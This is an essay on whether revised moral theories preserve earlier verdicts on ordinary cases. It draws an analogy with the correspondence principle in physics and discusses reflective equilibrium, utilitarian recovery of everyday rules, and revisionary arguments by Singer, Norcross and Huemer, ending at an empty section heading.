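# Do revised moral views preserve earlier verdicts on ordinary cases?

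## The correspondence principle in physics and its possible moral versions

Moral correspondence is the thesis that a revised moral view agrees with the view it replaces on ordinary cases and departs from it only at the margins. The idea comes from physics, where Einstein's relativity replaced Newton's mechanics but gave nearly the same numbers wherever anyone had tested the old equations. If moral change follows this pattern, a person who adopts a new moral theory, or a society that reforms its morals, will go on judging theft and broken promises much as before, and will judge differently only in rare or extreme situations. Whether it does affects how much people should trust today's moral judgements, and so matters to developers who train AI systems on them.

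Here, a verdict is a judgement that a particular act, or a narrow type of act, is right, wrong or permissible, for example "it was wrong of her to read his letters". A principle is a general moral claim, such as "people should respect one another's privacy", from which verdicts on many cases follow. In the comparison with physics, verdicts correspond to predictions and principles to laws.

### From Bohr to Post

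In 1913 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed a model of the atom in which electrons occupy only certain orbits, numbered outward from 1, and give off light only when they jump from one orbit to another. In classical physics, a circling electron radiates all the time, at the frequency of its circling and at whole multiples of it. The predictions differ greatly for the inner orbits. In hydrogen, a jump from orbit 2 to orbit 1 produces light at three times the frequency at which the electron circles in orbit 2. For a jump from orbit 100 to orbit 99, the two frequencies differ by only about 1.5%, and the difference keeps shrinking for orbits further out. Many physicists came to require that any quantum theory give the classical results for large orbits and large masses.

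They called the condition Bohr's correspondence principle, although Bohr meant something else by the name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohr's Correspondence Principle* explains that historians still disagree about what he meant. One candidate is a rule about which jumps an atom can make, and it holds for small orbits as well as large ones. When the physicist Léon Rosenfeld described the principle to Bohr as agreement between old and new predictions in the limit, Bohr protested that this was "not at all a principle. It is an obvious requirement for the theory".

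In 1971 the philosopher of science Heinz Post proposed what he called the General Correspondence Principle, which requires an acceptable new theory to account for its predecessor's success by turning into that predecessor under the conditions in which tests had confirmed it well. The new theory has to preserve only the well-confirmed part of the old one. Post's favourite example was the periodic table, whose ordering of the elements survived quantum mechanics even though the chemical atom had turned out to be divisible.

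Post offered the principle both as a description of three centuries of physics and chemistry and as a rule. Hartmann (2002) reports in *On correspondence*, a review of work on Post's ideas, that Post thought theories that broke the rule belonged in the "wastepaper basket". Post found one clear exception, quantum mechanics, which he thought physicists could not reduce to classical mechanics. He considered this a fault in quantum mechanics and kept the principle.

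Hartmann writes the requirement as S\* = T(L|Q), where S\* is the well-confirmed part of the old theory, L is the new theory, Q is the set of conditions to which one restricts L, and T translates the new vocabulary into the old. A moral version needs a counterpart to "well-confirmed" and a counterpart to Q that marks off the ordinary cases. Dardashti, Fischer and Harlander (2025) write in *The life cycle of scientific principles* that Post's principle is meant for any theory, "possibly even non-physical ones", but that critics want to confine it to a definite domain before anyone applies it.

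### A worked example

Kinetic energy is the energy a body has because it moves. In Newton's mechanics it equals ½mv², where m is the body's mass and v its speed. In special relativity it equals (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). The two formulas look unrelated until one expands the relativistic one for low speeds:

½mv² × (1 + ¾v²/c² + smaller terms)

The term in front of the bracket is Newton's formula, and the bracket contains the correction. At 300 metres per second, roughly the speed of a pistol bullet, v/c is about one millionth and the correction is about 0.75 parts in a trillion. At 11 kilometres per second, about the speed a rocket needs to escape the Earth, it is one part in a billion. At a tenth of the speed of light, Newton's figure is 0.75% too low. At half the speed of light, γ is 1.1547, so the relativistic energy is 0.1547mc². Newton's formula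 gives 0.125mc², which is about 19% too low. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, it is nearly 69% too low.

The error in Newton's formula for kinetic energy, ½mv², grows smoothly with v/c, the ratio of a body's speed to the speed of light. A physicist can compute this ratio in advance and so know how far a case lies outside the range where the formula is reliable. Nobody has proposed a comparable quantity for moral cases. The example also shows that a new law can give nearly the same numbers as the old one. Relativity replaced ½mv² at every speed, rather than adding an exception for fast bodies, but at low speeds the difference between the two formulas is too small to notice.

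### What new theories lose

Kinetic energy is a favourable case for the correspondence principle, but the historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought it a misleading guide to how science changes. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) argued that a new framework rebuilds a field from new foundations, and that the problems scientists can solve with it have a "large but never complete overlap" with those they can solve with the old one. The problems outside the overlap include what philosophers now call Kuhn-losses, which are successes of the old theory that the new one does not reproduce.

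The standard example comes from chemistry. Many eighteenth-century chemists held that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. They could also explain why metals resemble one another, since they thought all metals contain phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry of oxygen had no such explanation. Vihalemm (2000), in *The Kuhn-loss Thesis and the Case of Phlogiston Theory*, quotes Kuhn's view that the reform deprived chemistry of "some actual and much potential explanatory power". Chemists later recovered part of what was lost. They now describe burning and rusting as a transfer of electrons, and the essay *Lost in Innovation* points out that Lavoisier's focus on composition had left no place for this aspect of the reactions. Vihalemm disputes the example. He argues that Lavoisier did away with an older, pre-scientific notion of chemical "principles", and that the step from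 phlogiston theory proper to oxygen theory was more continuous than Kuhn supposed.

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan attacked the idea of a limiting case in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). He argued that an old theory is a limiting case of a new one only if the new theory assigns a value to every quantity in the old one, and nearly the same value under suitable conditions. Newton's ½mv² passes that test, but a good deal of nineteenth-century physics fails it. Physicists of that period made claims about the density of the aether, the medium in which they thought light travelled, but relativity assigns no value to that density because it has no aether. Copernicus likewise dropped the equant, an off-centre point that Ptolemy had used to set the speeds of the planets. Laudan also doubted that scientists care much whether a new theory retains parts of the old one. He knew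 of nobody who had criticised the wave theory of light for failing to preserve the mechanisms of the particle theory.

Saunders (1993) replies in *To What Physics Corresponds* that one can always find something that was lost, so the argument has to be about which losses matter. He thinks the mathematical core of the physics of motion has survived remarkably well. For example, the epicycles of Greek astronomy, circles moving on circles, survive in Fourier analysis, the modern method of breaking a periodic motion into simple components. But Saunders defends this only for dynamics, where mathematics and observation are unusually closely connected. He thinks similar considerations are unlikely to apply to any other empirical science, which is a reason to doubt that they apply to ethics.

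Most of Laudan's examples are entities and mechanisms that later theories dropped. He says that confirmed predictions are sometimes lost too, but he gives much less detail about them. So predictions in physics have survived better than the theoretical claims behind them, and one might expect moral verdicts to outlast moral principles in the same way.

Hartmann accepts that science has a great deal of continuity but denies that a single principle captures it. He sorts the links between successive theories into seven kinds, including shared terms, numbers, laws and mathematical structure. Bohr's model and modern quantum mechanics, for instance, give nearly the same values for the spectrum of hydrogen from very different assumptions. Nobody can tell beforehand which elements will survive a given change. Physicists working on high-temperature superconductors faced this problem. Some stayed close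 to the accepted theory of ordinary superconductors, others started afresh, and they could not use Post's principle to settle who was right. Hartmann (2007), in *Modeling High-Temperature Superconductivity*, concludes that a principle of this sort is "at best" one tool among those that might guide scientists.

### A description, a rule and a forecast

The popular slogan "It all adds up to normality" carries the idea into ethics. It comes from Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Quarantine* and became common on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Its first use there is for physics, to make the point that apples did not stop falling when general relativity replaced Newton's theory. In *Adding Up to Normality*, Ravid, Yudkowsky and PeerInfinity describe a weaker extension to ethics, on which moral debates "generally ought to end up explaining why you shouldn't eat babies".

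It is easy to agree with that and hard to say what one has agreed to. Moral correspondence can be any of three claims:

- A description: when people have changed their moral views, they have mostly kept their earlier verdicts on ordinary cases.
- A rule: anyone choosing among moral theories should reject, or at least distrust, a theory that overturns verdicts on ordinary cases.
- A forecast: later generations will agree with present-day people about the cases that are ordinary now.

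Shaffer (2008), in *Re-formulating The Generalized Correspondence Principle*, separates the principle as a description of science from the principle as a rule for it. He regards the description as historically false. That does not refute the rule, because people can break a sound rule, but he finds no adequate argument for the rule either. The description might also be true for reasons that do not support the rule. Hartmann considers such explanations for science, including the effort of starting from scratch and the career risks for junior researchers who stray too far from their teachers. People may hold on to moral verdicts for equally unimpressive reasons. Supporting the forecast requires both the description and some reason to think that future changes will resemble past ones.

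Stairs (2012), answering a question on the website AskPhilosophers, gives a direct argument for the rule. He grants that ordinary moral intuitions are fallible, but argues that if a theory implies that most common moral beliefs are wrong, the premises supporting it would have to be more credible than all the beliefs they overturn put together. This is a strong point against a theory that overturns most verdicts, but it has little force against one that overturns three or four.

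Each of the three claims is also ambiguous about what survives, which might be verdicts or principles. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone's well-being equally. Deontological theories hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person or breaking a promise, are wrong even when they would have somewhat better results. A deontologist who converts to utilitarianism may still condemn theft, lying and cruelty, but for new reasons. She has kept her verdicts and given up her principle, much as physicists kept the hydrogen spectrum and gave up Bohr's orbits. A father who believes that one must not harm children, and who stops smoking in the car when he learns what smoke does to their lungs, has kept his principle but changed his verdict on smoking there.

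Philosophers disagree about whether retaining principles or retaining verdicts matters more. *Common themes* (2014), a study of British moral philosophers of the early twentieth century, reports that Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore most trusted judgements about abstract principles, while E. F. Carritt and A. C. Ewing most trusted judgements about particular cases. If Sidgwick and Moore were right, a theory that kept the best principles but overturned many verdicts could still be an advance.

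Preserving earlier verdicts may also be too easy. Philosophers have found ways to build a consequentialist theory (one on which only outcomes decide what is right, as in utilitarianism) that matches the verdicts of a given non-consequentialist rival. *The big picture in normative ethics* discusses these methods and warns that some of their features threaten their relevance. The worry is reasonable, because if someone can tailor a principle to fit almost any set of verdicts, the fit is weak evidence for the principle.

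A revised moral theory may be unable to keep every common-sense verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* describes common-sense morality, the moral judgements and rules that most people in a society accept before theorising, as "a bit of a mess". Most people think it wrong for a surgeon to kill one person for organs that would save five, yet they react differently to other cases with a similar structure. Where two common-sense commitments really conflict, a consistent theory has to drop one of them. Moral correspondence can therefore only be a claim about how many verdicts survive, and which ones.

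### Ordinary for whom?

In this debate, "ordinary case" can mean a case that is common in daily life, one on which most people agree, or one that resembles the cases from which people formed their view. Returning a borrowed tool is ordinary in all three senses, but owning a slave in a society that practises slavery is ordinary in only some of them.

| Is slave-owning an ordinary case? | For a slave-owner | For an enslaved person | For a present-day reader |
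|---|---|---|---|
| Common in daily life | Yes | Yes | No |
| Most people agree about it | Yes, if only free people count: permissible | Doubtful, since the enslaved count too | Yes: wrong |
| Resembles the cases from which the person formed a view | Yes | Yes | Partly: remote from experience, but a textbook example of wrongdoing |

A present-day reader has almost certainly never encountered slavery but is surrounded by people who condemn it, so for that reader it is an ordinary case if "ordinary" means widely agreed on, but not if it means frequently encountered. For an enslaved person, slavery may be frequently encountered without there being wide agreement about it.

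Whether the abolition of slavery counts against moral correspondence depends on who decides which cases are ordinary. For a slave-owner, slavery was an ordinary case, so abolition overturned an ordinary verdict and counts heavily against correspondence. A present-day reader who judges ordinariness by frequency could class slavery as marginal and conclude that correspondence holds. A defender who chooses the observer after seeing which verdicts changed can explain away any counterexample. Laudan identified the same move in the philosophy of science, where some writers claimed correspondence only for "mature" sciences and then defined a mature science as one whose successive theories correspond. One of them, Władysław Krajewski, conceded that this made the thesis true by definition.

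A fair test of whether past moral revisions preserved earlier verdicts on ordinary cases first specifies whose judgment of what is ordinary it uses. That should be the judgment of the people who lived with the earlier view, including enslaved people when the question is what people agreed about. A forecast that future revisions will preserve today's verdicts relies on the judgment of someone alive now. Like the slave-owner, that person cannot know which everyday practices people will later condemn.

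### Nothing measures a verdict

The main difference between the moral case and physics is in what the later theory retains. Relativity reproduces Newton's figure for the energy of a bullet because that figure is right, to within any error an instrument could detect. An experimenter can fire the bullet into a block and measure the heat, and followers of Newton and Einstein will get the same reading. The measurement confirms the prediction, and any later theory has to match it.

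No instrument can test moral verdicts the way instruments test predictions in physics. Suppose a philosopher in a slave society had devised a new moral theory and checked it against the ordinary verdicts of the day, as a moral correspondence principle recommends. If the theory permitted slave-owning, he would have counted that as a success, and the check could not have shown him that the verdict was mistaken.

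Post's principle protects only the well-confirmed part of an old theory, so a moral version needs an account of when a verdict is well confirmed. Wide agreement is one candidate. Another is stability under reflection, which underlies reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and verdicts to each other until they cohere. Agreement among people with opposed interests is a better test in the case of slavery, provided the enslaved are consulted. Still, all of these are facts about what people judge, and a whole society can share an error. *Moral Intuition, Moral Theory, and Practical Ethics* recommends reasoning from existing moral beliefs, but it also warns that a person's beliefs about abortion, for example, may reflect a religious education that the person now rejects. It suggests starting instead from related beliefs that inspire more confidence. That is sensible advice,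 but confidence in a moral belief is much weaker confirmation than a physical measurement such as a thermometer reading.

Physics may be less secure than this contrast implies. Post admitted that the successful part of an old theory can look smaller from the standpoint of the new one, so physicists have no fixed list of past successes either. Hartmann tentatively explains continuity in science by saying that ties to an older theory make a set of beliefs more coherent, and he quotes the objection that coherence alone provides no "anchor to reality". These points weaken the contrast but don't remove it, because physicists use further experiments to revise their list of successes, and it is unclear what moral philosophers could use instead.

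This is a problem for the rule but not for the description or the forecast, because whether people keep a verdict is a question of fact, regardless of the verdict's merits. In physics, the rule is justified because the predictions it protects are true. In ethics, its defenders need a separate reason to believe that ordinary verdicts are mostly right. Stairs's challenge gives them part of that reason, because anyone who rejects a verdict relies on some other moral judgement, which nobody has measured either.

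## How philosophers fit moral theories to common judgements

Many moral philosophers follow a version of the correspondence rule. *Practical Equilibrium* (Eggleston 2010) describes the usual way to attack a moral theory. The critic invents a situation, works out which act the theory implies is right, and points out that most people would confidently call that act wrong. This attack works only if clashing with common verdicts counts against a theory. Philosophers who accept this don't all end up close to common-sense morality, because a clash can also be a reason to change the verdict.

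### Reflective equilibrium, step by step

Reflective equilibrium is the standard method for deciding whether to change a moral theory or a common judgement when the two conflict. Nelson Goodman proposed it for logic, and John Rawls later named it and brought it into ethics (Beisbart and Brun 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*). A small example from *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) shows the steps.

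One starts by collecting verdicts and setting aside those that seem unreliable. Rawls excluded judgements that people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. Suppose three verdicts are left:

- A judge must not have an innocent woman executed on false charges, even if that would save five hostages from rioters.
- A bystander may switch a runaway trolley away from five workmen onto a side track, where it will kill one.
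- A bystander on a bridge must not push a heavy man into the trolley's path, even if his body would stop it and save the five.

Philosophers then propose a principle that would explain these verdicts. One candidate is that a person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else. This fits the verdicts about the judge and the bridge, but it conflicts with the verdict about the switch, because switching the trolley also kills someone. Philosophers could give up that verdict, or they could weaken the principle so that it forbids creating a new threat but allows people to redirect an existing one. Either way, they test the result on further cases and keep adjusting until nothing needs to change. Judith Jarvis Thomson, the philosopher who made the switch case famous, long held that the bystander may throw the switch, but argued in 2008 that he must not.

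The judgements philosophers start from can also be general. Rawls writes that people have considered judgements "at all levels of generality", in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. For example, someone may be as sure that distance makes no moral difference as they are that a particular lie was wrong.

Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, summarises the method as a search for the smallest revision that makes a person's moral beliefs coherent. The size of a revision depends on how many beliefs change and how strongly the person held them. Revisions tend to be small because considered judgements are the method's main evidence, and giving one up removes some of the support for the final view. Rawls allowed for larger changes. He thought people might want to change their judgements once they saw the principles behind them, even if the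 principles fitted those judgements perfectly. Critics have still objected that the method keeps too much of what people already believe. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, quote Richard Brandt's complaint that it seems to be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices".

### How many commitments survive in formal models

Whether Brandt was right depends on how much the method changes, and descriptions of it were long too vague to tell. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into a computer model. The model's agent has a set of commitments, which are the sentences it accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles. Both come from a fixed stock of sentences with known logical links. Each combination of commitments and theory gets a score:

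Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F

A stands for account, which measures how closely the theory's consequences match the commitments. S is systematicity, which is high when a few principles have many consequences. F is faithfulness, which falls when the agent drops or denies a commitment it started with. The weights αA, αS and αF add up to 1. The agent chooses the theory that scores best with its current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats these two steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change.

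Freivogel ran the trolley example through this model with weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. If the agent keeps all three verdicts and lists each as a separate principle, account and faithfulness are perfect but systematicity is only 0.75, so the total is 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.10 = 0.9125. If the agent instead adopts the single principle against killing and reverses its verdict on the switch, account and systematicity are perfect, faithfulness falls to 0.9375, and the total is about 0.994. The agent therefore reverses the verdict. With weights of 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44, another combination from Freivogel's simulations, keeping all three verdicts scores slightly higher, at 0.975 against 0.9725. Whether the agent keeps its verdict on the switch thus depends on how much it cares about a simple theory compared with its old commitments.

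Beisbart and colleagues work through four examples, each with seven sentences. The agent keeps all three starting commitments in one example, three of four in another, and three of five and four of five in the other two. That makes 13 of 17, but these are illustrations, so the proportion is little evidence about real moral reasoning. In the example with four commitments, the agent drops one to remove a contradiction. In both examples with five, the starting commitments are consistent, but the agent still gives some up because no simple theory covers them all. The method can therefore overturn a verdict that contradicts nothing else the person believes.

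Later simulations show how much the starting point matters, though they give no overall survival rate. Freivogel generated 26,000 setups with random logical links and random starting commitments. In 2,444 pairs of setups, each of two different starting points led to exactly one equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (about 27%) it was the same one. Agents did move closer together, as the share of pairs with compatible commitments rose from 7% to 31%. Freivogel's separate study, *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, compared the model with deliberately conservative procedures, such as dropping a random commitment whenever the set is inconsistent. Over 11,250 setups, the model clearly did better only for certain weights, generally those that favoured account and systematicity.

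In *Virtuously Circular*, Freivogel (2023) proves that if faithfulness to earlier judgements has no weight, any consistent theory with a single principle gets a perfect score, as long as the agent accepts all its consequences and nothing else. A theory whose only principle is "break every promise" would then do as well as any other. So the method must give faithfulness some weight to provide any guidance, but the model can't determine how much.

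### How utilitarians recover everyday rules

Philosophers accuse utilitarianism of clashing with common verdicts more often than any other moral theory. Suppose a man has promised to help his neighbour move house on Saturday, but that morning he sees that he could do slightly more good by volunteering at a food bank. If the right act is always the one with the best results, it seems he should break his promise. Most people would say he should keep it, and utilitarians have found several ways to reach the same verdict.

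Henry Sidgwick examined the duties of common-sense morality one by one in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) and found that the rules were vaguer than they looked. People agree that one should keep promises, but they disagree about whether a promise binds if it was obtained by fraud, if circumstances have changed a great deal, or if keeping it would harm the person who received it. Sidgwick argued that the accepted rules generally promote happiness, that people tend to allow exceptions when following a rule would not, and that they turn to consequences when two rules conflict. He concluded that common-sense morality was already roughly utilitarian, though people did not realise it. In the case of the move, the neighbour has made plans around the promise, and broken promises weaken the trust everyone relies on. These harms may well outweigh the slightly greater good of spending Saturday at the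 food bank.

Sidgwick thought utilitarianism matched common-sense morality only imperfectly. The people who shaped the common rules had limited knowledge and sympathy, so he expected a utilitarian to want cautious reforms. He also departed from common sense in accepting that it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly.

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, a person with enough time and information works out which principles would do the most good if people generally accepted them. At the intuitive level, people follow those principles without calculating. Hare imagined an "archangel" who could always think critically and a "prole" who never could, and placed real people somewhere in between. A person deciding whether to keep a particular promise is likely to misjudge the consequences in his own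 favour, so he does better to follow a firm habit of keeping promises.

Brad Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) judges rules, instead of individual acts, by their consequences. On Hooker's view, the ideal code is the set of rules that would have the best expected results if the great majority of each new generation internalised it, and an act is wrong if that code forbids it. The difficulty of teaching a code also counts against it, which favours simple rules. A code that let people break promises whenever they expected a small gain would be hard to teach and would destroy trust, so the ideal code requires people to keep their promises in such cases. Hooker adds a rule that requires people to prevent disasters, even if they must break other rules to do so.

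Hooker holds that breaking the promise is wrong, whereas Hare holds that it may be right, even though the man should have been brought up not to consider it. Hare therefore keeps the habit of judging that promises bind, but on his view that judgement is not always true. Eggleston defends a method on which this is enough. He proposes that a theory can be in harmony with a moral conviction either by entailing it or by approving of people having it. A utilitarian who thinks that punishing an innocent person could in principle be right may still approve of people who find the idea unthinkable. This explains how utilitarians can be comfortable living among people with ordinary moral beliefs. But it preserves less than relativity does when it reproduces Newton's figures, because a person with the convictions Hare recommends will sometimes be mistaken about what is right.

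All three ways of recovering common judgements also depend on facts about people, such as how badly they predict consequences and how much they rely on one another's word. Nobody has measured these things well enough to calculate the best moral code, so when a utilitarian estimate supports a familiar rule, there is reason to ask whether the philosopher would have accepted a different answer. These theories can also conflict with common sense in extreme cases, which the next section discusses.

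### Arguments against common conduct

Other philosophers start from familiar moral beliefs and reach conclusions that would change how most people spend their money. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), written during a refugee crisis in East Bengal, Peter Singer asks the reader to imagine passing a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in would ruin one's clothes, but almost everyone agrees that walking past would be seriously wrong. Singer explains this with the principle that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance". Death from hunger is very bad, and a well-off person can help prevent it by giving up a few luxuries. Singer argues that neither distance nor the number of other people who could help makes a moral difference. He concludes that giving to famine relief is a duty and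 that spending the money on luxuries is wrong.

Peter Unger's *Living High and Letting Die* (1996) supports the argument with many more cases. In one, a driver finds a man by the road with a badly injured leg. Taking him to hospital would save the leg, but his blood would ruin the seats of the driver's vintage car, and repairs would cost more than $5,000. In another, someone throws away a letter from UNICEF, knowing that a $100 gift would save over thirty children. Most people condemn the driver and excuse the person with the letter, although helping the children would have cost less than a fiftieth as much and far more was at stake. Unger thinks people react this way because the injured man's need is conspicuous and the children's is not.

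Huemer sets out the conflict as three claims that most people find plausible:

- Refusing to save the child in the pond is seriously wrong.
- Refusing to give to famine relief is not seriously wrong.
- How conspicuous someone's suffering is makes no difference to the duty to help.

If Unger is right that conspicuousness explains the difference in people's reactions, we must reject at least one claim on this list. Singer and Unger keep the verdict about the pond and the principle about conspicuousness, and reject the verdict about famine relief.

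Their solution demands more than it first appears to. If someone who has already given away most of her income passes a child drowning in a pond, it would still be wrong to leave the child there. By the same reasoning, she still has to send the next donation, and the one after that. Huemer imagines a sceptic who replies that a duty to give away nearly everything is not obviously more plausible than denying one of the other two claims. Hooker's code would limit the duty by requiring people to help those in great need but letting them count what they have already given and stop once the total has become a significant sacrifice. This is closer to what most people believe, though it is harder to apply to the pond case.

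In "Puppies, Pigs, and People" (2004), Alastair Norcross argues against eating factory-farmed meat by describing a man called Fred who has lost the ability to taste chocolate. Fred can get it back with a hormone that puppies' brains produce under extreme stress, so he keeps puppies in small cages in his basement, mutilates them and then kills them. Nearly everyone thinks this is wrong, because the pleasure of chocolate doesn't justify that much suffering. But intensive farms cause severe suffering to pigs and chickens, and most people in rich countries could eat well without their products. If Fred acts wrongly, it is hard to see why someone who buys the meat for its taste doesn't also act wrongly.

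A defender of meat can point out that Fred hurts the puppies himself, while a shopper only buys something in a supermarket. Yet few people would excuse Fred if he paid somebody else to run the basement. One shopper's purchase is also unlikely to affect how many chickens a farm raises. Norcross answers that if, say, one purchase in many thousands leads a producer to raise thousands more birds, the expected harm of each purchase is still considerable. One could also deny that pigs have the moral standing of puppies, but pigs seem at least as capable of suffering as dogs. Norcross's argument is against causing severe suffering for a minor pleasure, so it doesn't apply to meat from animals that lived well and died painlessly. Singer goes further in *Animal Liberation* (1975) by arguing from the principle that similar interests deserve equal consideration whatever the species. Most people already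 apply something like this principle to human beings, and Singer extends it to other animals. A later section describes experiments in which researchers taught such arguments to students to see whether they would eat less meat.

Neither Singer nor Norcross asks people to abandon their morality and start again, so in that respect their arguments fit the idea of moral correspondence. But the arguments do not fit the claim that revised views depart from earlier ones only in rare cases. Few people ever pass a drowning child, and hardly anyone meets a man like Fred, but nearly everyone spends money on small luxuries and most people eat meat. Singer and Norcross keep verdicts that are ordinary in the sense that people agree on them, but overturn verdicts about everyday conduct. Relativity, by contrast, hardly changed the calculated results for everyday motion.

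### Huemer's case for larger revisions

Huemer thinks moral knowledge rests on intuitions, by which he means how things seem to a person before any reasoning. Philosophers with this view have usually stayed close to common-sense morality, but he argues that they should be ready to give up much of it. He objects that philosophers who use reflective equilibrium usually count intuitions and compare their strength without asking where they came from.

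He describes several reasons to be suspicious of intuitions besides the conflicts that Singer and Unger point out. People in many societies accepted slavery and infanticide, so upbringing evidently shapes intuitions. Natural selection would favour the belief that one's own children matter more than other people's, whether or not it is true. People also have an interest in some answers, since someone who decides that animals' interests matter may have to give up a favourite food. Such evidence can remove the reason for trusting an intuition without showing that the intuition is false. A man who learns that his conviction that incest is wrong comes from biological programming has less reason to rely on it, but nothing he has learned makes incest permissible.

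The philosopher Sharon Street doubts that reflection can correct contaminated judgements, because people can only check them against other contaminated judgements. Huemer replies with an analogy in which a detective separately asks six witnesses for the number plate of a getaway car. Two report the same plate and the other four each report a different one. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the detective should still believe the two who agree, since the chance that any two would give the same wrong six-character plate is about 1 in 145 million. In the same way, a large group of intuitions that fit together can be credible even if most intuitions are mistaken. Huemer recommends looking for such a group and distrusting intuitions that are peculiar to one culture, that would have helped people's ancestors to reproduce, or that favour the person who has them.

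Huemer gives special weight to formal intuitions, which constrain moral theories without implying that anything in particular is good or bad. For example, if it is wrong to do A, and wrong to do B given that one does A, then it is wrong to do both. Huemer uses this principle against the common belief that it can be wrong to harm one person to give another a slightly greater benefit. Suppose one act would lower Ann's well-being by 1 unit and raise Ben's by 2, and another would lower Ben's by 1 and raise Ann's by 2. On the common belief, each act may be wrong. Doing both leaves Ann and Ben each better off by 1, which hardly seems wrong. Huemer thinks conflicts like this could justify giving up the common belief, but he admits that there are other ways to resolve them. One is to say that an act is no longer a harm of the forbidden kind when the other act accompanies it. This reply is attractive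 because Ann and Ben would presumably both agree to the pair of acts, but neither would agree to be the only one harmed.

Huemer would reject most of conventional sexual morality, except what follows from general benevolence and respect for others. He is less sure about justice and individual rights, and he dismisses the idea that nobody knows whether a serial killer's murders were wrong. So even his programme preserves many common verdicts.

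Philosophers have traditionally replied to proposals like this that a theory loses support with every firm judgement it rejects. W. D. Ross thought that asking people to give up their actual sense of right and wrong to fit a theory was "nothing less than absurd". Eggleston is more flexible, but he agrees that a theory would have no plausible claim to justification if it implied that people's moral intuitions were thoroughly groundless. Like Stairs's argument in the previous section, this does little to protect any single verdict. Its force also depends on whether the judgements are independent. Huemer's detective can rely on matching reports only because the witnesses had no chance to confer. A hundred convictions from one religious upbringing are more like reports from witnesses who rehearsed together, and rejecting all of them may weaken a theory little more than rejecting one.

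Doubts about where a judgement comes from don't always favour the revisers. The verdict that people may keep their money is convenient for those who have it, but the verdict about the pond owes some of its force to the emotional effect of a child in plain sight, and Huemer lists emotion as a bias too. He also describes overgeneralization, in which people accept a general claim because it fits the examples that come to mind, and overlook the cases it gets wrong. Singer's principle about preventing bad things may seem obvious because readers are picturing a single pond and a single child. If so, the requirement that they give away most of their income could be a counterexample they had not thought of, rather than a discovery about their duties.

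### What agreement among theories is worth

People who trust common verdicts can point out that rival moral theories support those verdicts. Consequentialists, Kantians and contractualists (who derive morality from principles that everyone could accept) give very different explanations of why stealing is wrong, but nearly all of them agree that it usually is. Derek Parfit emphasized this agreement in *On What Matters* (2011), where he compared the best versions of the three approaches to climbers going up one mountain on different sides.

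According to the selection objection, this agreement may come from the way philosophers choose theories. If they discard every theory that permits breaking promises for convenience, all the remaining theories will condemn it. Those theories would condemn it even if it were permissible, because philosophers would have discarded the same ones. Agreement supports a verdict only if it is more likely when the verdict is true than when it is false. Here it is equally likely either way, so learning that the theories agree should not change anyone's mind.

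There is good evidence that philosophers select moral theories to fit common judgements. Eggleston collects statements saying so, including Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's remark that testing theories against intuitions about cases is "the most common way to choose among moral theories". Hooker says he prefers his theory partly because it matches people's considered convictions. That may be a sound reason to accept the theory, but the theory's agreement with those convictions can't then count as an independent reason to accept the convictions.

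Conversation can also produce agreement. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found it surprisingly hard for a simulated community to settle on a small number of equilibria, even though every member reached one. Brun and colleagues describe a later model by Baumgaertner and Lassiter in which agents could tell each other how they had judged a case. More communication made a group more likely to settle on the same principle. Moral philosophers read each other's work and teach each other's students, so they do not form their views independently.

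Philosophers do not reject every theory that clashes with common verdicts, which weakens the objection. Act-by-act utilitarianism has had able defenders since the nineteenth century, despite the counterexamples, and philosophers still debate Singer's conclusions about aid and animals. Since some unpopular theories survive, selection does not entirely explain the agreement among theories, but nobody knows how many others philosophers dropped early or never developed.

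The objection shows only that when philosophers choose moral theories for agreeing with common verdicts, that agreement isn't further evidence for the verdicts. It doesn't show that the verdicts are false or unsupported. Physicists also discard theories that conflict with measurements, and the agreement of the remaining theories doesn't make the measurements any more credible than they already were. Similarly, if the verdict that stealing is wrong was credible before anyone built a theory around it, it is still credible.

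A moral theory's agreement with common verdicts would be stronger evidence for the theory if those verdicts had played no part in choosing it. Sidgwick's argument comes closest to this. He thought he could derive the utilitarian principle from abstract, self-evident axioms, and he then compared it with the duties of common sense. If the axioms did not depend on those duties, the match would be some evidence for both. But Sidgwick knew the common verdicts long before he wrote down the axioms, and his estimates of what promotes happiness were loose enough that he could have adjusted them to fit. Philosophers could run a better test by fixing a theory first and then applying it to practical questions on which they had not yet formed a view, though they would still need a way to tell whether its answers were right.

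## Why theories that agree on familiar cases can disagree on extreme ones

If philosophers keep only the moral theories that match common verdicts, the remaining theories will agree on the cases those verdicts cover but may disagree on others. The blogger Scott Alexander (2018) argues in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* that this is normal in ethics. He thinks people fit every moral system to the same everyday cases, so the systems agree on those cases and diverge enormously in situations nobody has lived through. A familiar case, in this sense, is one that resembles the cases from which people formed their views.

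### Alexander's argument

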